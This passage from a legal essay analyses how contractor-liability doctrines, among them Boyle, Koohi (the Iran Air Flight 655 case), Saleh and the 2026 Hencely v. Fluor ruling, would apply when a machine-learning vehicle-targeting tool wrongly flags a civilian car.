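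This helps the vendor of a stock targeting tool if the Army does more than order it. If the Army tested the example tool for months, demanded changes and accepted the 1% rate in writing, its decision would be much like the one in *Getz*. A thorough legal review would be good evidence of that decision if the reviewers considered the feature that caused the harm.

Claims about warnings to users follow a separate rule. A supplier has to show that the government exercised its own judgment about the warnings, as the Army did when it took charge of the Chinook's manual. If the vendor of the example tool designed the analyst's screen on its own and left out the expected share of wrong flags, a family could sue over that omission even if the Army had set the threshold.

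In *Jones v. Goodrich Pump & Engine Control Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Second Circuit, the appeals court based in New York, considered a similar engine computer. An Army Little Bird helicopter crashed at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2011, about 36 seconds after the computer detected an anomaly and stopped adjusting the fuel automatically. Both pilots died. The families said the Army had never approved precise specifications for the computer, while the manufacturer said the Army had been heavily involved throughout. The court left that dispute to the trial judge, noting that the government must remain "the agent of decision".

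A third suit followed a 2020 crash off Greece that killed six members of the Canadian forces. Their helicopter's flight control system had overridden the pilots and forced it into a dive. The manufacturer blamed an unapproved maneuver. The parties settled confidentially after mediation, according to AVweb's *Sikorsky Settles Suit Over Military Helicopter Crash*, so the suit did not resolve the question.

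None of these cases involved machine learning or targeting. The suits over Iran Air Flight 655 did involve a combat system that helped a crew identify targets, but courts decided them mainly on the separate protection for combatant activities.

In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025) overstates the benefit of the defense by writing that it lets manufacturers end cases before costly litigation or discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The Chinook companies won without a trial, but they needed sworn statements from Army engineers and years of design records to do so. The Little Bird families were still in court twelve years after the crash.

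For a classified targeting tool, such records may be unavailable to either side. In the early 1990s, two appeals courts upheld the dismissal of suits over the missile defenses of the USS Stark, a frigate on which 37 sailors died in 1987. The courts reasoned that a trial would have exposed state secrets. A vendor can therefore win because of secrecy without proving any of Boyle's conditions.

### Updates, learned behavior and demonstrations

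In *Getz*, Army officials inspected the finished helicopter and signed a form certifying that it matched the specifications. That works for a machine that changes little afterward. If the example tool changes every week, a certificate signed in January is weak evidence about the version that flagged a car in June. The vendor would need to show that the Army approved the June version, or at least that the changes stayed within limits the Army had set. An official who approves 52 updates a year without test results is close to rubber-stamping them.

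Delaying an update can also cause harm. Task & Purpose's *Lawsuit filed by families of 160th SOAR pilots killed in crash revived* reports the Little Bird families' claim that the manufacturers offered civilian customers a free upgrade years before the crash. The families' lawyer said the companies did not offer it free to the military, which had no money to buy it. The Army later installed a different fix, a software update that took minutes.

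On those facts, both sides can use Boyle. If the Army understood the danger and decided to spend its money elsewhere, the defense protects that kind of choice. If the companies knew something about the danger that the Army did not, they fail the third condition and lose the defense. A vendor of targeting software should therefore tell the Army about every correction it makes for other customers and keep the Army's reply.

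Learned behavior fits the Boyle conditions less easily. The Army can specify a threshold, a set of training images and a test, but it does not specify errors such as mistaking farm trucks for military ones. A claimant would argue that the specifications did not cover the defect, so the government contractor defense does not apply.

The vendor would cite *Getz*, where the Army's specifications had not called for the electrical fault either. The court held that a product fails to conform only if its defect exists independently of the design, as when a factory assembles a part badly. A weakness that the tool learned in training is present in every copy, so it looks like part of the design. The vendor could add that the Army approved that design when it reviewed the training data and the results.

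The claimant has the better argument unless the Army's tests revealed the model's weakness with farm trucks. An engineer can read a fuel-control algorithm and object to a step in it, as the Army's engineers could in the Chinook case. But a reviewer can learn almost nothing about how a trained model handles farm trucks by reading its millions of numbers, so the Army did not judge that performance merely by approving the model. If the Army saw the error rate for farm trucks and accepted it, then it did make that judgment.

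The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. If officials sign the contract after watching the tool find 45 of 50 military vehicles on a test range, they have approved a result, like the cooling capacity of an air conditioner. The Ninth Circuit requires more than a specified level of performance. If the range had no civilian vehicles, the officials also learned nothing about false alarms. Officials who ran a long trial on realistic traffic, recorded the error rates and fixed the settings would come much closer to approving a specification.

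The timing of the officials' decision may also matter. A trial court in Florida rejected the defense in suits by service members who blamed 3M's earplugs for their hearing loss. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *3M Co. v. Baker* calls that ruling a loophole because it let people challenge government safety decisions made after the company had designed the product. The appeals ended by agreement in October 2023, so no higher court settled the question.

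The Chamber has a fair argument, since an official who studies a finished product and accepts a known risk has still exercised judgment. But the argument works only if the official considered that particular risk, which will be harder to prove when the company finished its design before the Army became involved.

Vague contracts can also deprive vendors of the defense. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, denied it to an engineering company that residents blamed for flooding in Hurricane Katrina. Judge Smith, writing for the court, found that the specifications for the company's work were not reasonably precise.

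Skubisz-Gonzalez sees the same danger in the Army's mixed-reality headset, which Microsoft began developing in 2018. A 2022 Pentagon audit found that the product description contained no measure of user acceptance, although that was the Army's only criterion for judging the headset. Anduril took over the contract in April 2025 and now writes software for Microsoft's hardware, so a court would also have to decide which company was responsible for a failure. The same problem arises with Maven, which has several suppliers.

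Vendors also sell much of this software as a service, while *Boyle* concerned equipment. In 2008 the Pentagon told contractors that the decision did not protect those who supply no equipment. But Justice Scalia, writing for the majority in *Boyle*, saw no reason to treat a dike builder differently from a helicopter manufacturer. The better test is whether the government directed the feature at issue, regardless of whether the contract calls the software equipment or a service. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling supports this test by confining *Boyle* to government decisions that a contractor "merely carried out".

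### The SAFETY Act

In 2002 Congress wrote a version of the defense into law for technology that prevents, detects or responds to terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies had feared that one failure of a security product could ruin them. The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for two levels of liability protection.

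The lower level, designation, caps a company's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also sends claims to federal court and rules out punitive damages. The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defense. Before certifying a product, the department reviews its design and decides whether it will work as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

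Certification is therefore easier to rely on than *Boyle*. The seller can write the specifications itself, and the customer can be a stadium or an airport instead of the government. A stock product can be certified even if it would fail *Boyle*'s first condition. The department also reads the Act as adopting the defense in the form it had in 2002, so the narrower language the Supreme Court used in 2026 may not affect certified products.

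But the Act applies only to claims that arise from an act of terrorism, as determined by the secretary of homeland security. The terrorism must have caused harm in the United States or to an American airliner or ship. If a US aircraft bombs a family's car abroad, the family has no such claim, so a certificate would not help the vendor of the example tool.

The Act would help the same company if it sold a version that screens vehicles at the gate of an American base. If that version missed a truck bomb, the vendor could rely on its certificate. If it flagged a harmless driver and a guard shot him, the Act would not apply because there would be no act of terrorism. The Act mainly protects sellers when their products miss threats, but civilians near a battlefield are at greater risk from false alarms.

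Software updates are a problem here too. The department grants protection to the product it reviewed for a period of years, and a change that significantly reduces the product's safety or effectiveness can end that protection. The vendor would have to compare each update with the reviewed version.

Courts have said little about these questions. After a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of concertgoers in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred the victims' claims because MGM's security contractor held a certification. MGM settled with the victims in 2019, before any court ruled on that argument.

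## Iran Air Flight 655 and the makers of the Aegis system

Besides the government contractor defense, which depends on what the government specified, military suppliers have a second protection that blocks claims arising from combat. Federal courts based it on the combatant-activities exception, which keeps the US government immune from claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of its forces "during time of war". The exception does not mention contractors, but in the closest precedent for targeting software, a court extended it to companies that had built the combat system of a ship whose crew had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

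### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On July 3, 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both military and civilian aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser's crew shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

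The ship carried Aegis, a computerized system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. Its tapes preserved the radar data and most operators' actions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that these records differed sharply from what the crew remembered.

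| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use | A military code, taken to mean an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude at firing | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its assigned airway | Moving into an attack position |

The first error was misidentifying the airliner. To query an aircraft's transponder, the identification supervisor had to set a range window over the aircraft on his console. The window did not follow the aircraft, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that morning, so the military code he saw probably came from an aircraft on the ground. Aegis's main computers never attached that code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and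 another operator put that label on the large screen.

The crew then got the aircraft's altitude wrong. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small text display on their own consoles. In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, one operator called out that the aircraft was descending, although his display must have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which falls as an aircraft approaches. Navy medical experts suggested that he was unconsciously fitting the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

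One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Even so, he recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the range window follow the target. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. He doubted that the errors changed the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship would have looked hostile anyway. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The military's leaders therefore disagreed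 about causation, which anyone suing the makers would have had to prove.

Without the tapes, the crew's version might have gone uncorrected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. But investigators could not extract data from the display system that the captain and his senior advisers used, so the tapes do not show what those officers did at their consoles. A modern targeting tool would leave the same gap in the record if it logged its own recommendations but not what the person approving them looked at.

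### The suits against the makers

In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), families of four passengers sued the United States and 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its equipment. Their claims included negligent manufacture and strict liability, under which a seller pays for harm from a defective product even if the seller was not careless. Judge Tashima of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. He saw no standard by which a court could judge whether sailors had taken reasonable care in combat.

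In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected that view. The heirs of some of the dead had sued the government for operating the ship carelessly and several companies, including General Electric and RCA, for defects in the design of Aegis. They argued that the carelessness and the defects had both contributed to the misidentification. Judge Reinhardt, writing for the court, held that judges can decide such cases, particularly when the families seek only money and not an order directing commanders. The court ruled against the families on other grounds.

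The combatant-activities exception barred their claim against the government. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that a "time of war" exists when the executive deliberately sends US forces into an organized series of significant hostile encounters with another nation's military. The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careless.

He explained the exception through the purposes of tort law. Tort law encourages caution, but Congress would not want sailors to hesitate in battle. It compensates victims, but war harms countless innocent people, and it would make little sense to pay only the few whom American forces injured by negligence. It also punishes wrongdoers, but few Americans would want to punish sailors for acts meant to save their own lives.

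The companies had no sovereign immunity, so the court needed another basis for protecting them. *Boyle* had based the contractor defense on a different exception in the same statute, and Reinhardt reasoned that the combatant-activities exception could displace tort law too. He wrote that one purpose of the exception was to recognize that in wartime "no duty of reasonable care" is owed to people against whom the military directs authorized force. Aegis was meant partly to protect American crews, but not enemy forces or "persons associated with those forces". If the Navy owed the passengers no duty of care, its suppliers owed them none either.

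The court therefore did not need to apply *Boyle*'s three conditions. Nobody had to show that the Navy had approved a large screen without altitude, or that the makers had warned of its dangers. *Koohi* therefore protects vendors far more than *Boyle* does. The example tool's vendor would probably lose the *Boyle* defense if it hid the tool's weakness with farm trucks, but under *Koohi*'s reasoning this would not matter, because the vendor owed the people in the truck no duty of care.

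### Whether the reasoning fits civilians

The passengers were civilians on a scheduled flight. The court linked them to the enemy through the shared airfield, the nearby combat and the pilot's failure to answer the ship's calls, none of which they controlled. Fogarty also held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly toward a battle. But he found that the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the distress frequency, and that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

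In *Koohi*, "no duty" means that civilians cannot collect damages under tort law when attackers fail to take care to spare them. The law of armed conflict still requires attackers to take that care.

Reinhardt's reasons are much weaker for a company than for a crew. An engineer who designs a screen in peacetime isn't under fire, and more care at that stage would not make a sailor hesitate. A screen that showed altitude might have helped the captain decide faster. A damages award against a manufacturer also doesn't punish anyone for defending his own life. Reinhardt's point about compensation is stronger, since a family whose relative died because of faulty software would be paid while a neighboring family bereaved by a lawful strike would get nothing. But tort law regularly compensates victims of carelessness and not victims of unavoidable accidents.

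The argument from the product's purpose fits Aegis better than it fits the example tool. Aegis defended ships, while the example tool is meant to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, so sparing civilians is part of its purpose. A court could accept *Koohi* for a ship's defenses and still hold that a company selling such a tool owes some duty of care to the people in the vehicles it classifies.

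A more practical reason for barring these suits is that, to decide whether the display or the operators caused the mistake, a jury would have needed to hear testimony from the sailors and closely examine the captain's judgment.

Iran also sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The companies could not be defendants in that court, and a settlement between governments does not decide whether a product was defective. The Ninth Circuit had already dismissed the claims against the makers without examining the design, so neither case resolved whether a better display would have saved the airliner.

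### From equipment to people at Abu Ghraib

In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended the protection for companies that build equipment to companies whose staff work beside soldiers. Former detainees at Abu Ghraib, a US military prison in Iraq, and widows of other detainees had sued Titan, which supplied interpreters, and CACI, which supplied interrogators. The plaintiffs alleged beatings, electric shocks, rape and attacks by dogs.

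The trial judge had protected contractors only if the military had exclusive operational control over their staff. Titan met that test, but CACI did not, because its managers kept some oversight. The appeals court voted two to one to adopt a wider test and dismiss the remaining claims against both. Under the wider test, a wartime claim fails if the contractor was "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority". Judge Silberman, writing for the majority, objected that the trial judge's test would discourage companies from telling their staff to report abuse, because those instructions would count as evidence of company control.

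*Boyle* requires a conflict between a particular government decision and a particular duty under state law. Silberman held that in combat, applying any state tort law creates that conflict, and he called the result "battle-field preemption". He cited *Koohi* for the view that tort duties do not belong on the battlefield. He also feared that suits would draw soldiers into long court proceedings and make contractors unwilling to work in war zones. The rule did not cover contracts that specify only results, because the military does not command how that work is done.

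Judge Garland dissented, pointing out that the statute expressly excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency and that nobody claimed the government had ordered or authorized the abuse. The contracts called for interpreters and interrogators, so the companies could have obeyed both their contracts and state law. He thought the majority gave contractors more protection than soldiers, who are shielded from such suits only if the attorney general certifies that they acted within the scope of their jobs. He also asked why courts that borrowed this exception should not also borrow the one for claims arising in a foreign country, which would end nearly every suit over a war abroad.

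The Pentagon's own rules supported Garland's position. They made contractors responsible for supervising their own employees, outside the military chain of command, and in 2008 the department had warned contractors that they could face civil liability. To limit the burden on soldiers, Garland suggested that judges could delay testimony until troops came home or, if necessary, until the war ended.

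The judges also disagreed about what victims could get without a lawsuit. Silberman noted that the Army could pay detainees under the Foreign Claims Act, and that Saleh had received $5,000. Garland replied that the Act gives victims no right to payment, since officials decide whether to pay and no court can review their decision.

Garland's reading is closer to the statute, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the *Saleh* test. But his dissent is of limited use to someone harmed by targeting software. He distinguished *Koohi* because sailors had fired the missiles and the military had authorized the force, whereas nobody had authorized the abuse at Abu Ghraib. When an army aircraft destroys a car that the example tool wrongly flagged, the military has also directed the force. The vendor could therefore rely on *Koohi* even if the judge agreed with Garland about *Saleh*.

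### How Aegis differs from present targeting software

The Navy apparently controlled the design of Aegis, since Fogarty addressed his proposed changes to the Chief of Naval Operations. Responsibility for Maven is divided among several suppliers, and some features may never have come before an official who could approve or reject them. That lack of review would weaken a vendor's defense under *Boyle* but would make no difference under *Koohi*.

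Another difference is that Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed accurately and left the crew to identify the aircraft, while the example tool itself flags a vehicle as military. The Flight 655 families had to argue that a poor display led the crew to misread accurate data. A family whose car the tool had wrongly flagged could point to an error in the product's own output, which would make causation easier to explain, though an analyst still approved the flag. However, the Ninth Circuit counted tracking and identifying the aircraft, as well as firing at it, as combatant activities, and a court that followed that ruling would probably treat flagging a vehicle the same way.

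In both cases a person made the final decision, but under very different pressure. Captain Rogers had less than a minute and believed an enemy fighter was closing on his ship. The example tool's analyst has about thirty seconds for each flag because of the army's staffing and choice of threshold, which the army could change. Nothing officials have disclosed suggests that the school in Minab looked like an immediate threat to anyone. Reinhardt's worry about hesitation in battle has little force when planners have time to check a target, although his rule covers planned strikes as fully as split-second decisions.

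His definition of "time of war" may leave more room for claims, because it refers to fighting with the military forces of another nation. The United States has also used Maven against an armed group in Somalia, and a claimant from there could argue that *Koohi* does not cover that campaign. The vendor would answer that the D.C. Circuit applied the same exception to the detention of prisoners in Iraq months after the 2003 invasion.

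## Hencely v. Fluor and the limits set in 2026

*Koohi* and *Saleh* protected contractors whose work was part of combat, even if the military had never ordered the conduct that caused the harm. In April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, a suit against a company accused of failing to supervise a suicide bomber on an American base. The ruling makes it easier to sue military contractors, but it is less clear how much it helps a family whose car an American aircraft destroyed, because the attacker in *Hencely* was an enemy.

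### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb put on an explosive vest and walked toward a five-kilometer race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much worse attack.

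Nayeb worked in the base's vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics contractor at the base. The Army's "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and the Army had cleared Nayeb although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. Its security rules required Fluor to keep him in constant view and to escort him everywhere except at his work site.

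According to the Supreme Court's account, Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors did not understand who was responsible for watching the bomber. He kept his job despite sleeping at work. He checked out tools he did not need and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor did not escort him to the exit after his shift, relying on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. On the day of the attack, the bomber went undetected for nearly an hour. The investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision "the primary contributing factor".

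Hencely could not sue the Army, so in 2019 he sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligence. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, ruled against him in 2024 under a test taken from *Saleh*. The court assumed that Fluor had disobeyed the Army but held that this did not change the result.

### Why the Court let the suit proceed

The Court held 6–3 on April 22, 2026, that federal law does not displace state tort law where the government "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found no statute or constitutional provision that expressly barred Hencely's suit. The combatant-activities exception covers only the government, and Congress has protected contractors by name in other laws, such as one on atomic weapons testing.

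Fluor therefore depended on *Boyle*. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* did not strictly govern, because it concerned a contract to buy equipment and a different exception. But its reasoning counted against Fluor. In *Boyle*, the helicopter's manufacturer could not follow both its contract and the state-law duty the father proposed. Fluor could have followed both its contract and state law, because the Army had told it to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave them unsupervised.

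The Fourth Circuit had reasoned that any state tort duty conflicts with federal interests in combat. Thomas answered that the exception concerns the combatant activities "of the military", so it protects the military's own decisions. He adopted a test from the Second Circuit's *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, Inc.* (2021). In that case, families alleged that a contractor's air traffic controller gave careless instructions to the pilot of a civilian plane that hit a mountain near Kabul. Under the *Badilla* test, federal law overrides state law only if the challenged action can reasonably count as "the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision.

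The test requires more than general approval. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the military in *Badilla* had approved the international aviation standards that applied to the controllers' work, but only at a very general level. The Second Circuit required the military to have specifically authorized or directed the action that gave rise to the claim, and the contractor lost on that point. Likewise, an army's approval of the example tool does not cover every change the vendor later makes to it.

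Thomas also limited *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.*, the 1940 case about the Missouri River dikes, although Fluor had not invoked it. *Yearsley* protects a contractor sued for doing exactly what the government lawfully asked, but not one that exceeds its authority or whose authority was invalid.

Fluor argued that, even without *Boyle*, the Constitution barred the suit by assigning war powers to Congress and the president. The government agreed, although the Army had blamed the company. Thomas responded by citing old cases in which courts had awarded damages for wartime acts. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had acted on the Navy secretary's orders, because the orders exceeded what Congress had allowed. Given that ruling, it would be odd to exempt a company that ignored its orders from damages.

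### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, did not defend the Fourth Circuit's test. He argued that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and forbids the states to wage war, so state tort law cannot interfere with how the government fights. The Court has long inferred such limits from the Constitution's structure, as when it stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank in 1819. On this view, it does not matter whether Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law.

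Alito thought a trial would inevitably involve judging the Army. Taliban supporters had attacked Bagram repeatedly, yet commanders gave Afghans jobs there because they hoped to build the economy and draw former fighters away from the insurgency. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which would not be in court to answer. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" defense. The company could demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders about why they cleared Nayeb. A jury might then decide whether the officers or Fluor had been careless.

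He also feared that soldiers who sue contractors would question their own commanders under oath, which could damage discipline. Contractors might weigh a commander's instructions against what a jury could think of them years later. The court might also have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016.

The empty-chair argument is the hardest to answer, because a company can still blame the absent military when a claimant sues only over the company's own mistakes. The vendor of the example tool would have even more reason than Fluor to blame the military, since an analyst approved the flag and a commander ordered the strike. But Alito's rule would also protect a company that broke explicit orders, and the Army gains little from protecting such a company. Alito left open whether Hencely could have sued under federal tort law instead, but did not identify a claim that would have allowed this.

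### What is left of Koohi

Neither opinion cites *Koohi*, so the Court did not rule on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists the D.C. and Third Circuits' tests as examples of those *Hencely* overturned but does not mention the Ninth Circuit's.

*Koohi* rested partly on the idea that tort law has no place in combat. That idea is hard to reconcile with *Hencely*, where the test is whether the military made the decision at issue. Thomas only assumed that the military's interest in its battlefield decisions can displace state law at all, so a later Court could narrow the protection again.

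It is harder to dismiss *Koohi*'s other reason, that nobody owes a duty of care to people targeted with authorized military force. The issue did not arise in *Hencely*, because no American force was directed at the injured soldier. A vendor would also point out that he was an American on his own base, protected by security rules that Fluor had agreed to follow, and that Fluor supplied services, not a weapon or a combat system. Thomas did not rely on Hencely's nationality, and he distinguished service contracts from equipment contracts mainly to show that *Boyle* did not directly apply. But a judge who wanted to confine the ruling could use all of these differences.

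A Ninth Circuit panel must normally follow *Koohi* unless a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it, so a vendor sued in California could still win an early dismissal. Courts elsewhere are free to reject it. The better approach is to ask whose decision the family is challenging, since *Hencely* makes that the central question. The Flight 655 families might still have lost under this approach if the makers could show that the Navy had approved the display after considering its risks, but they would at least have been entitled to see the evidence.

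### Four claims against the vendor

Suppose the example tool flags a civilian car on the quiet road, where only 1% of vehicles are military. An analyst approves the flag, and an aircraft destroys the car. The family sues the vendor in a court that applies *Hencely* and does not follow *Koohi*.

| What the family blames | Whose decision was it? | Does federal law bar the claim? | What could change the answer |
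|---|---|---|---|
| An undisclosed faulty update | The vendor's | Probably not | The army learned of the fault and chose to keep the new version |
| A known false alarm rate kept from the army | The vendor's | Probably not | The army had measured the true rate itself |
| A threshold set by the army | The army's | Probably | The vendor delivered a different threshold or hid its effects |
| The commander's decision to strike | The army's | Almost certainly | Very little |

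The faulty update is the closest match to *Hencely*. In this example, the contract required the vendor to report every update with new error rates, but the vendor silently installed one that raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The tool now wrongly flags 1,485 civilian vehicles a day, and 77% of its flags are wrong. Like Fluor, the vendor has broken its instructions, and a state-law duty to test and report updates would add nothing to what the contract already required. If the contract allowed updates without notice, the vendor could argue that the army had authorized them, but *Badilla* suggests that such general permission is not enough.

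In the concealment claim, the vendor tells the army that the false alarm rate is 0.1%, although its own tests showed 1%. The army expects about 50 wrong flags a day on the quiet road and gets 495. The vendor may not have broken any instruction about the software itself, so it could argue that the army authorized the product it received. That argument should fail, because the army never decided to accept a risk the vendor had concealed. *Boyle*'s third condition, the duty to warn of known dangers, leads to the same result.

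If the army knew the error rates and set the loose threshold anyway, *Badilla* would bar a claim over the threshold. As under *Boyle*, the family could still sue if the vendor had decided on its own to leave a warning off the analyst's screen.

A claim that the commander should have looked for confirmation before ordering the strike challenges the military directly. The vendor did not make that decision, so the claim against it would probably fail under ordinary tort law as well.

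The vendor will argue that all four claims challenge the military because each ends in a strike. *Hencely* suggests otherwise, because its test depends on the action the claimant complains about. The family therefore has a reason to defend the commander, while the vendor has a strong reason to describe the military, its customer, as reckless. The family's best argument is that the commander acted sensibly on what the tool showed him and that the vendor had made the tool unreliable.

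### Obstacles that remain under ordinary law

Escaping preemption only lets a claim proceed. The family still has to prove it, and software makes that harder.

Strict liability generally applies only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two readers who had trusted its mushroom encyclopedia and eaten poisonous ones. The court treated the book's contents as ideas rather than a product, but it compared aeronautical charts to a physical product, a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. The tool's flag is more like a chart than an encyclopedia, because people rely on it to show where something is. The issue matters less for the faulty update and the concealed rate, because the family can sue for negligence,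 as Hencely did, without showing that anything is a product.

In California, a vendor might escape strict liability by calling its software a service, but lose the *Boyle* defense for the same reason. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, generally limits *Boyle* to military equipment, while three other appeals courts have applied it to civilian contracts.

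The family must prove causation in two parts, the first being that the vendor's fault produced the flag. If the faulty update added errors without fixing any, 990 of the 1,485 wrong flags are new, so there is a two-in-three chance that the old version would have cleared the car. That exceeds the usual civil standard of more likely than not, but judges are often reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone. Running the old version on the original image would settle the question if someone had kept both.

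The family must also show that the analyst's approval did not break the chain of causation between the flag and the strike. The claim about the concealed error rate is strongest on this point, because the vendor led the analyst to believe that one flag in ten was wrong, which gave him a reason to approve quickly. Against the claim about the update, the vendor can argue that a careful analyst would have noticed so many extra civilian cars. A log showing that the analyst spent four seconds on the flag would help the vendor if it also showed that he ignored a clear warning, but it would help the family if it showed that he had 1,935 flags to get through.

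How much a vendor pays can depend on how the state divides fault. Alito noted that under South Carolina law, any fault by the Army would not reduce Fluor's liability for compensatory damages. If the family won $5 million, the vendor might owe all of it even if the jury thought the Army was mostly responsible. In a state that counts the fault of absent parties and limits each defendant to its own share, a vendor that was 20% at fault would owe $1 million.

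Foreign law may also apply. South Carolina courts normally use the law of the place where the injury happened, which for Hencely was Afghanistan. Alito complained that the Afghan Civil Code of 1977 has 2,416 articles but covers fault, causation and shared liability in a sentence each. The majority replied that American courts have long applied foreign law, and that both sides here had relied on South Carolina's. A family from Minab might have to prove Iranian law through experts, unless the vendor also preferred to argue under its home state's law.

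A judge might still dismiss the suit as a political question. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument from Fluor in 2024 because it did not yet appear that the trial would require judging whether military decisions were reasonable. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) thinks the issue could return, since courts most often dismiss on this ground when the contract limits what the contractor can do. The vendor of the example tool could raise it by blaming the commander. A judge should be careful about dismissing the suit on that basis, because any contractor can turn a dispute about its own software into one about military judgment.

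State secrets may be the greatest obstacle. The government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and for a targeting tool that could include the threshold, the error rates and the image of the car. The privilege can hurt either side. CACI, the Abu Ghraib contractor, argued unsuccessfully that the Army's secrecy had made it defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back". In *Hencely*, according to Alito, the government had not ruled out using the privilege. But Hencely started with an Army report that named Fluor as the main cause, which a family harmed by a targeting error would rarely have.

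### Other rulings in 2026 and the choices before Congress

In February 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* made it harder for contractors to get out of a lawsuit early. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado, where detainees had to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO argued that the government had authorized this, and it appealed immediately when the trial judge disagreed. The Court held that *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit, so a contractor that loses on that defense must wait until the case ends to appeal. A vendor would therefore have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial first. Wiley Rein expects this to strengthen claimants in settlement talks, and says courts probably must treat *Boyle* the same way.

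The Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026), decided five days before *Hencely*, helps vendors move suits from state to federal court. Louisiana parishes had sued Chevron in state court over oil drilling during the Second World War, when the company was refining aviation fuel for the military. Chevron could move the suit because the drilling was closely related to the refining, even though its contract did not specify how to obtain the oil. The example tool's vendor could therefore probably move a family's suit to federal court even if the army had never directed the feature at issue. The federal judge would still have to apply state tort law, and the vendor would need a plausible federal defense.

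*Hencely* has had less effect on the oldest suit against a battlefield contractor, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. The Fourth Circuit first upheld a jury verdict for three former Abu Ghraib detainees, but in August 2026 it ordered their claims dismissed. It did so because another Supreme Court ruling had closed off their claims under international law, not because of any protection for contractors.

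Congress could restore the protection that *Hencely* removed. The Congressional Research Service's August briefing lists options but mentions no pending bill. Congress could overrule the decision, write the decision's test into statute, protect only contractors that follow specific government commands, or exclude contractors from the combatant-activities exception. The last two would suit targeting software better than a general immunity, because a vendor would still be liable for hiding its software's error rate.

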